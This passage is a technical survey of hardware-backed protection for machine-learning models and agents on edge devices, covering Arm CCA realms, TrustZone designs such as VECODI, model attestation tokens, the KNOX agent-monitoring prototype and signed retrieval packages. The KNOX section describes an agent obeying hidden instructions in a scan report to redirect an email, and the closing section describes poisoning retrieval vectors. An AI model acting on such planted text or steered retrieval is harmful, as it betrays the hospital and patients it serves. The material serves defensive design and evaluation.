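Abdollahi and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5.15%. They list 4.08% for the travel planner with Llama, but their times give 4.9%. Inference alone slowed by up to 6.57%. In three of the four cases, more than half of the total slowdown came from virtualisation itself, and the realms added the rest.

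A chatbot that takes almost five minutes to answer is not practical, but the board is slower than a modern phone and ran the models without an accelerator. The timings cover only the agent and model realms, with no third-party application. They also exclude launching and attesting the realms and sending the models, so they don't measure how much time a check before every session would add.

CCA has since begun to reach data centres. Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server processor includes CCA functions, according to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*, and Microsoft's *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement* (2026) announced an early preview of virtual machines that run on it. Customers may still be unable to create realms on the processor, and CCA support in a server chip doesn't help the owner of an edge device.

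### What a check before every session would need

AgenTEE attests each realm once per launch and then leaves the asset there for as long as the realm runs. If the gateway worked this way, the hospital could disconnect it from the network after launch and keep using the model after the licence expired, until the gateway restarted. A restart would erase the realm's memory and require a new attestation.

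To check every session, the company would first have to make the realm lose access to the model when a session ends. The realm's software could erase the decrypted weights and their key, and the company could confirm that this software was present because the initial measurement covers it. The gateway could keep an encrypted copy of the model on its disk, so the server would only need to send a short key for each session instead of hundreds of megabytes.

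The next session would then start with a new nonce and a new token. But the initial measurement stays the same for the realm's whole life, so, like Android's record of a clean boot, it wouldn't reveal an attacker who took over the inference engine after launch.

The token would also have to cover the governance state. CCA provides extensible measurements, which a realm can update after launch, and the RMM includes them in the token. The realm could record hashes of the model, policy and licence in these measurements for the company's server to check. To end a session on time without contacting the server, the realm would need a clock that the hospital can't turn back.

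### Realm keys derived from the device and its software

At the Politecnico di Torino, Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues (2026), in *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA*, propose a simpler way to recognise an approved realm again. Their design uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard for deriving keys from a device secret and the measurements of its software. Only the chip's read-only boot code can use the device secret. It combines the secret with a measurement of the monitor, and each later stage adds the measurement of whatever it starts next:

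S₀ = F(device secret ‖ monitor measurement)

S₁ = F(S₀ ‖ RMM measurement)

S₂ = F(S₁ ‖ realm measurement)

Here F is a one-way function, so nobody can work out its input from its output, and ‖ joins two values. The RMM derives the realm's private keys from S₂ and never gives them to the realm. Changing the monitor, the RMM or the realm's image changes S₂ and therefore the keys.

A signature from the expected key therefore shows that the expected software started on the expected device. Ferro and colleagues call this implicit attestation. When the hospital installs the gateway, the company could examine a full token and record the realm's public key. For each later session, it would send a challenge and check the signature, without comparing all the measurements again.

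The keys reflect the software only as it was when it loaded. Ferro and colleagues accept that an application inside a realm may have vulnerabilities. An attacker who exploits one could ask the RMM for signatures just as the legitimate application does. Two copies of a realm with identical settings would also have the same keys, so a signature can't show how many copies of the model the hospital is running.

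A security patch for the RMM would change the keys of every realm on the device, so the company would have to register them again. Data encrypted under the old keys would become unreadable. Ferro and colleagues leave the problem of preserving data through an update, while preventing rollback to a vulnerable RMM, to future work.

Ferro and colleagues apply the design to machine learning at the edge, with the model and system prompt in a realm and the ordinary operating system preparing the input. In one of their examples, a handheld ultrasound scanner, the operating system handles the images before the realm receives them and collects the results through memory it can read. A compromised operating system could therefore read patient data, which the design is meant to prevent. The realm signs its results, so a hospital server could detect later changes, but the signature can't show that the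 operating system supplied the right patient's image. Ferro and colleagues expect only a marginal increase in delay but report no measurements.

### Encrypted WebAssembly models in TrustZone

The TrustZone prototype from Vandenberghe and colleagues runs on hardware that developers can already buy and keeps its root key in the device's fuses. They compile a model into WebAssembly, a portable program format, so nobody has to rewrite it for the secure world.

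AgenTEE needs a network connection at every launch because that is when the company decides whether to release the model. The TrustZone prototype starts offline, so a hospital could restart its gateway during a network outage and keep using it.

Memory is tighter in TrustZone than in CCA. Vandenberghe and colleagues tested MobileNetV2, an image classifier whose file is 13.59 MiB. When they compiled it as a native program for the secure world, it grew to 14.9 MiB, too large for OP-TEE, the secure world's operating system, to load. The WebAssembly version ran because its runtime obtains memory from outside the application's reserved space, which leaves less memory for the other trusted applications. The Llama file in AgenTEE's tests was about fifty times larger than MobileNetV2's.

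Most of the slowdown comes from the portable format, WebAssembly. On PolyBench, a set of numerical programs small enough to run natively in the secure world, WebAssembly ran 22% slower than native code in that world. Moving the WebAssembly version from Linux into the secure world added only 1.4%. The MobileNetV2 timings show a similar pattern.

These timings start after the program is decrypted, so they exclude start-up. In a separate test with files from 1 to 10 MiB, decryption time grew in proportion to file size. The choice of models is also limited because the conversion tool supports only about half the operations in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models.

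### When a GPU or neural processor does the work

Both AgenTEE and the WebAssembly prototype run their models on the main processor, which can be very slow. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the main processor with the neural processor on a Rockchip 3588, the chip on AgenTEE's test board. Running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the main processor took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments). The neural processor read prompts 12.5 times faster and generated answers 1.3 times faster.

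On most edge devices, the normal world controls the accelerator. If a realm sends it unencrypted weights, a compromised operating system can copy them, along with the patient's image and the intermediate results. It can also change the results before they return to the realm. The attestation token remains valid because the realm's software hasn't changed. The realm still protects whatever stays inside it, such as the agent's code.

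Some designs send only part of the model to the accelerator or disguise the weights first, as Amulet does. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker can use publicly available models to defeat several schemes that disguise weights, but this doesn't show whether Amulet's method would fail. They also discuss TEESlice, which keeps the privacy-sensitive parameters in the TEE. It requires changes to the model and special training, and it still leaves some parameters outside the TEE.

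TZ-LLM instead lets the secure world take over the whole neural processor for short periods. The full driver has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it needs, so moving it into the secure world would greatly enlarge the TCB. Wang and colleagues leave scheduling and power management to the normal-world driver and add a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world. When a protected job is due, the small driver uses TrustZone's hardware controls to block the normal world from the neural processor, then runs the job.

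Tests on real TrustZone hardware compared the protected system with an unprotected version that also used the neural processor. Protection increased the average wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and task, and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt it. The hospital's technicians could attempt such an attack on the gateway.

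The planned solution in CCA is device assignment, which gives one realm exclusive use of an accelerator. As Mordaunt describes it, the accelerator first presents its measurements and certificates. The realm, or a verifier acting for it, compares them with reference values. If the realm accepts the device, the RMM gives the device access to the realm's memory and keeps the hypervisor and other realms out. If the device's security manager later detects a forbidden change in the device's configuration, it puts the device into an error state. The device can leave that state only through a reset, which clears any confidential data.

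Linux developers were still adding support for device assignment in July 2026. Arm says that Fujitsu's MONAKA, a server processor, uses device assignment to extend realm protection to accelerators. AgenTEE's designers expect to use it for faster inference but have not tested it. An accelerator that cannot produce the required evidence stays outside every realm, so even on a CCA gateway, a company with an older graphics card would have to choose between slow inference and exposed weights.

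## How VECODI requires a signed permission for every inference

AgenTEE's realms need a processor that can run virtual machines, but many sensors contain only a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory and no hardware for virtual memory. *VECODI* (Khalil Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) describes a research prototype that protects a model on such a chip. The prototype uses TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, and checks permission before every inference instead of once per launch.

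Suppose the radiology company also makes a wearable heart monitor, which the hospital lends to patients. A small model on the monitor classifies heart rhythms and sends the results to a clinic. The company worries that someone will copy the model, either by reading it from the device or by querying it enough times to train an imitation on the answers. The clinic worries that malware will send it false results.

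VECODI gives the company a usage budget, which limits how many inferences the device will perform. It gives the clinic a proof of execution, which is signed evidence that named code ran to completion and produced a given output.

### Three rejected designs

The simplest design runs everything in the normal world. It is fast and needs only one copy of the model, but it exposes the weights and the attestation key to malware.

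Running everything in the secure world hides the model but takes too much memory. The device would need an encrypted copy of the model in flash and a decrypted copy in secure memory, but the test model takes up 76.375 KB and the test board has only 64 KB of secure memory. The sensor driver and the inference library would also have to move into the secure world, where a bug in either could expose the device's keys.

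A third design runs the model's sensitive layers in the secure world and the others outside it. This saves secure memory, but the secure world still needs inference code for its layers. The processor also loses time whenever the calculation moves between worlds.

Khalil Kiri and colleagues conclude that the model should run in the normal world, as long as the secure world can keep other normal-world software away from it.

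### Memory that opens only during a run

The third environment, called Shangri-La, occupies ordinary normal-world memory. It depends on a TrustZone-M feature that lets secure-world code relabel memory regions while the device is running. Normal-world code can use regions labelled Non-Secure, but accessing a Secure region triggers a hardware fault.

The secure world labels the inference program's code and data Secure while the program is idle, so other software cannot read or change them. Just before a run, the secure world relabels them Non-Secure and starts the program. The program therefore runs without access to the secure world's own memory, so a bug in the program cannot expose the keys there.

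The model's memory is open during the run, so the secure world has to keep other software from running. Because the chip has only one core, the secure world can do this by turning off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to other work. When the program finishes, the secure world locks the memory before it turns interrupts back on.

The chip treats memory as Secure unless one of eight configurable regions marks it otherwise. To lock one block of normal-world RAM, VECODI covers the memory on either side of it with separate regions, and it does the same in flash. These four regions and the three reserved for the firmware leave one spare. A second protected program elsewhere in memory would need two more, so the board can protect only one such program at a time with this layout.

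### Five functions from installation to erasure

The secure world controls the process through five functions. Provision, which only a trusted party can call, sets up the device at the factory or through a secure update. The company encrypts the private part of the model and installs it in ordinary flash with the inference program. The secure world then stores a record containing the decryption key, the company's public key, the user's public key, a usage limit and a usage count of zero. It identifies the record by a hash of the program, its entry point and its data, including the encrypted layers.

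Authorize changes the user or the limit. The company signs a message containing the user's public key, the new limit and the program's identifier. The secure world checks the signature and overwrites the old values. It does not reset the usage count, so limits are cumulative. If the hospital has used up a budget of 100 inferences and buys another 100, the company must sign a limit of 200.

Create prepares the program to run. It hashes the installed code and data and looks for a matching record. If malware has changed anything, there is no match and Create fails. Otherwise, Create labels the memory Secure and decrypts the private layers into RAM.

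Execute performs one inference. The hospital signs a request that specifies the next usage count, the input settings, the program's identifier and whether to produce a proof. If the request passes its checks, the secure world runs the program with a fresh stack (its temporary working memory). Afterwards, it erases the stack, locks the program's memory and saves the new count.

Destroy erases the decrypted layers and returns the memory to the normal world. The record and its count remain, so nobody can renew the budget by destroying the program and creating it again.

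### How the counter blocks replay and overuse

If u is the count in the hospital's request, Execute goes ahead only when

usage < limit and u > usage

Each signed request in VECODI includes a usage number u, which the monitor stores as the new usage count after running the model. Suppose a hospital has used 41 of its 100 allowed inferences. It signs a request with u = 42, the monitor runs the model, and the stored count becomes 42. If malware sends the same request again, the monitor refuses it because u must be greater than the stored count. Malware cannot change u to 43 because the hospital's signature covers it.

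Each run increases the count by at least one, so the number of runs cannot exceed the limit. The limit applies even to the hospital, which holds both the device and the key that signs requests. A thief who takes the monitor without that key cannot run the model.

The printed rule lets a user skip numbers and doesn't require u to stay within the limit, so a user could sign the largest number the counter can hold. After one run, no later request could contain a larger number, and a new permission wouldn't help because Authorize doesn't reset the count. Requiring u to equal usage + 1 would prevent this.

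The monitor saves the new count after the run, so if it restarts partway through, the same request will work again. An interrupted run returns no result and no proof, but some devices reveal an answer in other ways, such as by switching on a light. Saving the new count before the run would prevent this reuse, although a crash would then use up one inference.

The count also has to survive power cuts and resist attempts to restore an older value. VECODI assumes the device has secure persistent storage for this. The prototype extends Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source secure-world system for Arm microcontrollers. According to Trusted Firmware-M's *Protected Storage Service Integration Guide*, its rollback protection works only when the chip has non-volatile counters and encryption is on. The guide also warns that, with this protection, the service's lifetime depends on how many writes the storage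 and counters can endure. A monitor that classified a heartbeat every ten seconds would save a new count 8,640 times a day.

### Evidence that the program ran

Ordinary attestation, including the Arm format in IETF's *PSA Attestation Token* (2024), shows only which software is on a device. Malware could therefore leave the approved heart program untouched, never run it, and send the clinic its own result instead.

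Proof of execution deals with this problem. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) explain that attestation alone doesn't show that code ran, that it finished or that a given output came from it. Malware could change the code before it runs and restore it before the attestation. An earlier scheme, SMART, attested the code and then started it, but couldn't detect whether malware interrupted the code and kept it from finishing.

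De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reversed the order, so the device runs the code first and attests afterwards. In their design, later named APEX, a hardware module controls a one-bit flag that software cannot write. As *ASAP* (2022) explains, the flag is 1 only if the code executed properly, and the attestation covers the flag, the code and the output. VECODI doesn't need this extra module because TrustZone-M lets the secure world supervise the run and sign the result only if the program finishes.

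The secure world uses the device's attestation key to sign the following items together:

- the inference program
- the usage count
- the identifier of the model and other data
- the input settings
- the output
- the company's public key

If malware changes the diagnosis or attaches the proof to a result from another model, the proof fails the clinic's check. The clinic doesn't need to see the heart recording, because the inference program reads the sensor itself and the proof leaves out the raw reading. This protects the patient's privacy, but the proof can't show who was wearing the monitor.

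The usage count also serves as a nonce, so the clinic needs to know which count to expect. Khalil Kiri and colleagues suggest that the clinic ask the provider. The count shows the order of the runs but not when they happened, so someone could hold back the hospital's signed request and run it the next day. If the company wrote its program to accept a random value as one of the input settings, the clinic could rule this out by supplying one, because the proof already covers those settings.

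The proof also depends on an uninterrupted run, so the monitor cannot respond to anything else for more than a second. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses this problem on the same model of microcontroller. Its system, PEARTS, lets a real-time operating system interrupt the program while the secure world watches for interference, and it reports to the verifier where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted. VECODI's designers suggest adopting ASAP's method, which permits interrupts but protects the program and the table of interrupt handlers from changes. They have not built this extension.

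### The cost of one inference and of ten

The prototype runs on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board with a 110 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor, 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of RAM. The test model is a ResNet, a type of image classifier, and the prototype encrypts only its last three layers, which take up 38.625 KB. The other 37.75 KB stay readable in flash. These are the average times over 100 executions:

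| Step | When it happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | For each new permission | 457.03 ms |
| Create | Once per session | 76.57 ms |
| Execute | For each inference | 1,161.76 ms |
| Proof of execution | For each inference that needs one | 230.38 ms |
| Destroy | Once per session | 2.64 ms |

Khalil Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, over a baseline in which the same inference took 1,160.93 ms. They intended the baseline to run entirely in the secure world, but the model didn't fit there, so they timed the same design in the normal world.

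The 0.07% figure excludes session setup, session teardown and the proof. The designers count the proof as part of the baseline's overhead too, because a secure-world system would also have to sign its results for a verifier to trust them. This is reasonable for comparing two secure designs, but a company adding protection to a monitor that doesn't yet sign its results would have to count the proof as extra overhead.

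The published times make it possible to work out the cost of a whole session. The totals below assume a new permission at the start and a proof for every inference:

| Session | Total time | Overhead if the baseline signs results | Overhead if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inference | 1,928.38 ms | 537.07 ms (38.6%) | 767.45 ms (66.1%) |
| Ten inferences | 14,457.64 ms | 544.54 ms (3.9%) | 2,848.34 ms (24.5%) |

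In a longer session, setup adds less time per inference, but the proof still adds about 20% to the time of each unsigned inference. The comparison with the baseline doesn't show how long it takes to check the hospital's signature. Authorize takes 457 ms and does little except verify one signature. Execute also has to verify a signature, yet it takes only 0.83 ms longer than the baseline, which authenticates requests too. The check must therefore be included in both times or in neither, and an unprotected monitor wouldn't need it.

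The designers suggest replacing the signatures with shared-key cryptography, which takes less computation. Anyone who could check a proof would then also have the key to forge one, so the company might have to do all the checking itself. The designers also suggest processing several readings in one run with a single proof. Execute would then have to deduct every reading from the budget, or a batch of ten would count as one inference.

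A separate test with images from a camera gave similar results. Ten inferences took an average of 1,428.42 ms each, compared with 1,427.57 ms in the baseline.

VECODI adds 1,523 lines of code to the secure world, whereas the secure-world baseline would need 34,865, mostly for the inference library. VECODI's count covers Authorize, Create, Execute and Destroy, but not Provision or the rest of Trusted Firmware-M. It stays the same when the company changes its model or sensor.

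### Choosing a budget when half the model is readable

VECODI leaves the size of the budget to the provider. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what would be too large. The attackers used 50,000 queries to train an imitation of a small ResNet that sorted images into ten classes. The imitation agreed with the original on about 83% of images, even though the attackers saw only the original's final labels. The queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board.

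At VECODI's speed, 50,000 queries without proofs would take about 16 hours, so the device's slowness would not protect the model for long. But a monitor that classified a heartbeat every ten seconds would also reach 50,000 queries in less than six days of normal use, so a count alone isn't enough to distinguish a patient from an attacker. Limiting the rate would help, but Execute checks only a total and has no clock.

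An attacker may also need far fewer queries when part of the model is readable. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five ways of partitioning a model:

- hiding the layers nearest the output
- hiding the layers nearest the input
- hiding randomly chosen layers in between
- hiding the weights with the largest values
- hiding the non-linear layers and disguising the others

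The attacker started with the exposed part of the model and similar models from the internet, then trained an imitation on the victim's answers to a small number of queries, less than 1% of the size of the training set (under 500 for a set of 50,000 images). The imitations were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made with the whole model hidden. Exposing the whole model raised this only to 4.24 times.

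Zhang and colleagues blame the usual practice of training a model first and partitioning it afterwards, when the private training data may already have influenced every layer. Their design, TEESlice, avoids this by using the private data only to train small additions to a public model.

VECODI's test hid the last three layers, which is a version of the first method. Zhang and colleagues hid only the final layer in their test, and nobody has reported the same attack on VECODI's ResNet. Still, a limit of a few thousand inferences could be too high for a model with half its weights exposed.

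VECODI can encrypt the whole model instead. Create took steadily longer as the private part grew, from 19.32 ms for 5 KB to 76.57 ms for 39.5 KB. If that trend continued, preparing all 76.375 KB would take about 138 ms. The decrypted model would occupy about 40% of the normal world's 192 KB of RAM, but hiding the other half of the model seems worth an extra 61 ms per session.

### Replaying an older permission

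Khalil Kiri and colleagues ran one test for each type of attack in their plan. Normal-world code tried to read the private layers in RAM and to overwrite the protected program in flash, and both attempts caused hardware faults. The team then replayed a used inference request, sent a request after the budget had run out, and forged the program's identifier. The secure world rejected all three without changing its stored state.

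The VECODI paper doesn't report replaying an Authorize message or discuss whether a replay would work, so the answer has to come from analyzing the printed algorithm. The signed message contains the user's key, the limit and the program's identifier, but no version number, date or nonce. The secure world accepts any such message with a valid signature. Neither appendix adds a version number, nor does the shared-key variant.

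As printed, the design would accept an older permission with a higher limit. Suppose the company signs a limit of 1,000. After 200 inferences, it discovers that a technician is misusing the monitor and signs a new limit of 200. The hospital installs the new permission, and the monitor stops. If the technician kept the first message and can use the hospital's signing key, they can replay the message to restore the limit of 1,000 and run another 800 inferences. They can't run more than that because the usage count never decreases.

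If a former user still had the matching private key, replaying that user's permission message would likewise restore access until the count reached the old limit.

The company could put a version number in each permission and have the secure world accept a permission only if its number is higher than the last one accepted. The stored number would need the same protection as the usage count. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* requires a version counter to survive power loss, never decrease and never wrap around to zero.

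A version number wouldn't help if the hospital refused to deliver the new permission. Small budgets protect the company both when the hospital withholds a new permission and when someone replays an old one. If the company only ever raises the limit by 100 inferences at a time, every older permission allows fewer inferences than the current one. Someone who replayed an older permission could interrupt the service but couldn't gain extra inferences. With small budgets, the company would have to issue permissions more often, and the monitor would need a way to receive them.

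### What the company and the hospital take on trust

VECODI's threat model includes an attacker who reads the flash memory. Like the threat model of the TrustZone prototype from Vandenberghe and colleagues, it excludes fault injection, side channels and invasive attacks, although anyone who holds the monitor could try them. For example, a fault that made the processor skip the comparison between usage and limit would let the device exceed its budget.

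Faking a sensor is easier. Huckelberry and colleagues connected a microcontroller that imitated the camera and fed in images of their choice. On a VECODI device, the inference program would read such a signal through the correct connection, and the proof would still be valid.

Malware might also reach the inference program through direct memory access (DMA), in which other hardware copies memory without involving the processor. While the program is idle, its Secure label blocks these transfers. During a run, the label is Non-Secure, and turning off interrupts doesn't stop a transfer that malware has already started. The design assumes a controller that can restrict DMA, so the prototype may prevent this attack, but the printed algorithm doesn't show how, and none of the reported tests covered it.

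Both sides also have to trust the company's inference program. Khalil Kiri and colleagues accept that a bug in it could make the results unreliable, although the secure world would stay safe. A bug could also leak the model. Although the program's code is no longer in the secure world, the program is still, by the usual definition, part of the TCB for the claims that the model stays secret and the diagnosis is correct.

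The hospital also takes a risk, because the company's program can read everything else in the normal world, including patient data. Interrupts are off while the program runs, so the monitor would stop responding if it got stuck in a loop. VECODI assumes the provider is trustworthy, but the hospital doesn't have to rely entirely on that. The program is unencrypted, so the hospital can have someone examine it before use, and each proof then shows whether the same program ran.

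## How ML-EAT and KNOX report on the model and its rules

VECODI's proofs identify the model on the heart monitor by a hash, but most attestation evidence has no entry for a model. A gateway with genuine hardware and current firmware could load last year's model, or the right model with a changed rule about when to withhold a diagnosis. An Android certificate or a realm's initial measurement might not reveal either problem.

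### A second token for the model

An entity attestation token (EAT) is a common format for evidence. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), now a proposed IETF standard, defines the format. A token consists of a set of claims, a signature and a header that identifies the signing algorithm. Each claim pairs a label with a value, such as a firmware version, and developers can add their own claims.

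ML-EAT uses this format to describe a machine learning model. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices*. A peer-reviewed version, *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, followed in February 2025. ML-EAT is an early design, and the researchers proposed its claims about models themselves.

A device that uses ML-EAT produces two tokens. The first is the Arm PSA token, which identifies the chip and gives a hash and version number for each piece of firmware. The device signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The second token describes the model, and the device signs it with a key from the device's manufacturer or another company. The tokens are separate because the chip manufacturer supplies the program that makes the first one and doesn't intend other developers to modify it.

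The device links the tokens by putting a hash of the first inside the second, so an attacker can't combine the device token from a healthy board with the model token from another board. The second token also contains a 32-byte nonce from the verifier.

The claims about the model include:

- its identifier, version and publisher
- a hash of its weights
- a hash of the public key that the device uses to check updates
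- the training dataset and the date of the last update
- its accuracy, memory use and speed
- its layers and the software framework that runs it

The manufacturer prepares the token during training, and the device later fills in little more than the two hashes and the signature. If the token gives an accuracy of 94%, that figure is the publisher's claim, and the device has not tested it.

The model's hash also includes a nonce, so a verifier needs a copy of the weights to recompute it. The radiology company has a copy, but a regulator might not. The prototype passes the model to the secure world for hashing in 12 KB pieces, through a buffer that both worlds share. If the normal-world application fills that buffer, malware that took over the application after start-up could also supply pieces of the approved model while running a different one.

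### What the model token costs

The prototype runs on an STM32H573I-DK, a development board with a 250 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor, 2 MB of flash and 640 KB of RAM. Its test models detect unusual machine sounds. The chip manufacturer's secure software takes up 360 KB of flash and 140 KB of RAM. Once the application is installed, 1,281.8 KB of flash remains for a model. A device that keeps a second firmware slot for updates has half that space, too little for the largest test model, which takes up 1,067.64 KB.

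The two tokens together take up at least 1,084 bytes, and the board needs at least 27.8 ms to produce them. These minimums apply when the tokens leave out the description of the layers and use a model hash that the manufacturer stored in advance. A stored hash identifies the model that left the factory, so it can't reveal a later change. Secure boot partly makes up for this because the prototype's model is part of the signed firmware image.

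The layer description increases the model token from 537 bytes to 9,468, or to 4,218 if numbers replace its text labels. With a fresh hash and encrypted layer details as well, the check could take up to six times as long as an inference, which the researchers assume takes 15 to 20 ms. A check of about a tenth of a second hardly matters at the start of a session that lasts for hours, but it would take up most of the processing time if the device repeated it before every inference.

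The tests covered memory, token size and time. The researchers did not report replacing the model to see whether a verifier would notice.

Number labels only work if everyone agrees on what they mean. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard claims for a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the rules on what data an agent may use during inference. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, so it doesn't have the authority of a standard.

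### Adding the rules to the signature

A correct hash of the weights doesn't show how a device will behave, because other software can change the model's output. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls the rules that make these changes an inference policy.

Suppose the gateway's model is drafting a sentence about a scan and gives the next word a 70% probability of being "routine" and 30% of being "urgent". A rule outside the model then multiplies the probability of "routine" by 9/7 and divides that of "urgent" by 3, so "routine" appears 90% of the time and "urgent" 10%. A different model, trained to give 90% and 10% without any rule, would produce the same results. Camargo proves that this holds in general, as long as the rule never has to produce a word to which the model gives zero probability. Someone who sees only the output therefore can't tell whether a bias comes from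 the weights or from the rule.

Camargo therefore proposes a signature that covers both:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here K is the signing key, H is a hash function, and t is the time. The four hashes cover the weights θ, the inference policy I, the sampler settings S (which control how the software picks each word), and the serving code C. The proposal has no prototype or measurements.

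On the gateway, the policy file might contain a line that withholds any draft with a confidence below 0.90. A technician who is tired of missing drafts changes it to 0.60. At the next pre-session check, the company's server compares these values, which are shortened and invented for the example:

| Item | Reference value | Value from the gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f0c… | 4f0c… | Match |
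| Inference policy | 91ad… | c37e… | No match |
| Sampler settings | 08b2… | 08b2… | Match |
| Serving code | e65f… | e65f… | Match |

The signature is valid and the weights are correct, but the server withholds the model's key because one hash is wrong. The technician can't substitute the old hash without the signing key.

The server can detect that the policy file changed, but not which line changed or whether the change matters, so even an extra blank line would lead to a refusal. When the company revises the policy, it has to remove the old reference value, or the hospital could go back to the earlier version.

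The technician might leave the approved file in place for the measurement but have the software load another one. The hash of the serving code protects against this only if the approved code hashes the same bytes it later uses. The time t also depends on the gateway's clock, so the company should add a nonce.

Camargo's formula omits the model's standing instructions and retrieved documents, either of which can change the output as much as the policy can. A later list in the same paper adds both but omits the serving code and the time. A working version would need all of these elements.

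### A record of what an agent did

This kind of signature shows which rules the gateway had at one moment. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a research prototype that also records how a program applied the rules to each action. It was designed for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test AI systems under the EU's AI Act before selling them. A company in a sandbox wants to hide its model's weights from the regulator, who wants evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

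KNOX runs on server hardware with Intel TDX, which protects virtual machines much as Arm's realms do, and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own TEE. Duddu and colleagues expect the design to work with Arm CCA too, but it would still need an accelerator that can produce evidence, which most edge devices lack.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to summarise a scan report and email the summary to the patient's doctor. Before the work starts, a planner model turns the request into a policy manifest. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions they need, the laws that apply and the stopping conditions, such as a time limit. A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. Only the executor reads outside material that might contain hostile instructions.

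A program called the reference monitor checks each tool call before it runs. It hashes the proposed call, including details such as the email address, and compares that hash with the hash of the next call in the manifest. If the executor follows hidden text in the scan report and changes the address, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the email. For disclosures of personal data, the monitor also uses a language model to assess whether the action complies with privacy law.

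Exact matching also blocks harmless changes of plan. If the report gave a newer address for the doctor, the executor couldn't use it. Duddu and colleagues accept this because they want regulators to consider the share of blocked actions when deciding whether an agent is ready for use.

### One hardware signature for the whole record

KNOX records each tool call, check and result as a node in a graph. The monitor hashes the contents of node i to get a measurement mᵢ, then combines it with the node's sequence number and the previous value in a chain:

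cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting a node or swapping two changes the last value. The graph splits into branches when several agents work in parallel, so KNOX also computes a structure root, a hash of how the nodes connect, which changes if a branch is missing.

Anyone could invent a record and compute a consistent chain for it, so the TEE hardware signs the final chain value and the structure root at the end of the run. Together, these two values cover every node.

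The individual checks need signatures too. A hardware attestation takes about 4 ms, so KNOX creates a signing key inside the TEE at start-up and includes its public half in the hardware attestation. A verifier can then trust signatures made with that key, which take about 0.1 ms each. Signing fifty checks this way would take about 9 ms, including the one attestation, compared with 200 ms for fifty hardware attestations.

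A regulator can check the record offline. It recomputes the hashes, confirms that the model's weights match the claimed model and compares each permitted call with the manifest. There are three possible results:

- **Complete:** the final chain value and structure root match the ones that the hardware signed.
- **Unfinished:** the hashes are consistent with one another, but there is no valid hardware attestation.
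- **Altered:** a hash doesn't match, a sequence number is missing, a link is broken or an attestation is invalid.

A crash can leave an unfinished record, but a company could also create one by deleting the last few nodes and the attestation, so the regulator shouldn't assume nothing happened after the final node. If the monitor itself stops the agent, for example at a time limit, it adds a signed node recording the stop.

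The published checks don't count runs, so a company could repeat a request ten times and submit only the record with the fewest blocked actions. A monotonic counter in each record would reveal the missing runs.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with 40 simulated services, such as email and online shopping, whose tools returned placeholder responses. The monitor blocked every attempted tool call that was outside the plan and enforced every stop, but it can't detect what happens inside a tool. In a separate set of 100 cases involving forbidden system calls, the monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding filters in the operating system raised this to 100%.

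All the checks together added between 0.023% and 0.083% to a single agent's running time, and at most 0.419% when several agents worked in parallel. The percentages are small partly because the models took seconds or minutes on each task. They also exclude the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which was below 7% in other benchmarks.

### Approved text with misleading vectors

KNOX records what an agent reads, but the record doesn't show whether the material was accurate or relevant. This matters for a device that answers questions from stored documents.

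Suppose the gateway runs a language model that answers staff questions from the hospital's guidelines without an internet connection. The gateway uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it finds relevant passages in the guidelines and adds them to the model's prompt. It finds them by comparing the embedding vector of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of the passages. A smaller angle between two vectors means a closer match.

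Computing these vectors can be slow. One embedding model took about 29 minutes to process 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. So publishers often send the text and its vectors together in a signed package.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, point out that the signature shows who published the package but not that its vectors represent its text. An insider could give a harmless passage a vector that gets it retrieved for unrelated questions. Reviewers who read the text would find nothing wrong. Attestation wouldn't detect this, because the device would still hold the package the publisher approved.

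The device could recompute each vector and compare it with the publisher's. Processors round numbers differently, so it would have to accept small differences, and an attacker can use that tolerance. Suppose the right passage is 40° from the question and the next closest is 45° away, a margin of 5°. If the device tolerates a difference of 8°, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector until it is only 37° from the question, which puts it first. An attack like this succeeds when

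margin < arccos τ

where τ is the lowest cosine similarity that the device accepts between the two versions of a vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. A publisher or hospital can use it to calculate how many questions are exposed without carrying out an attack.

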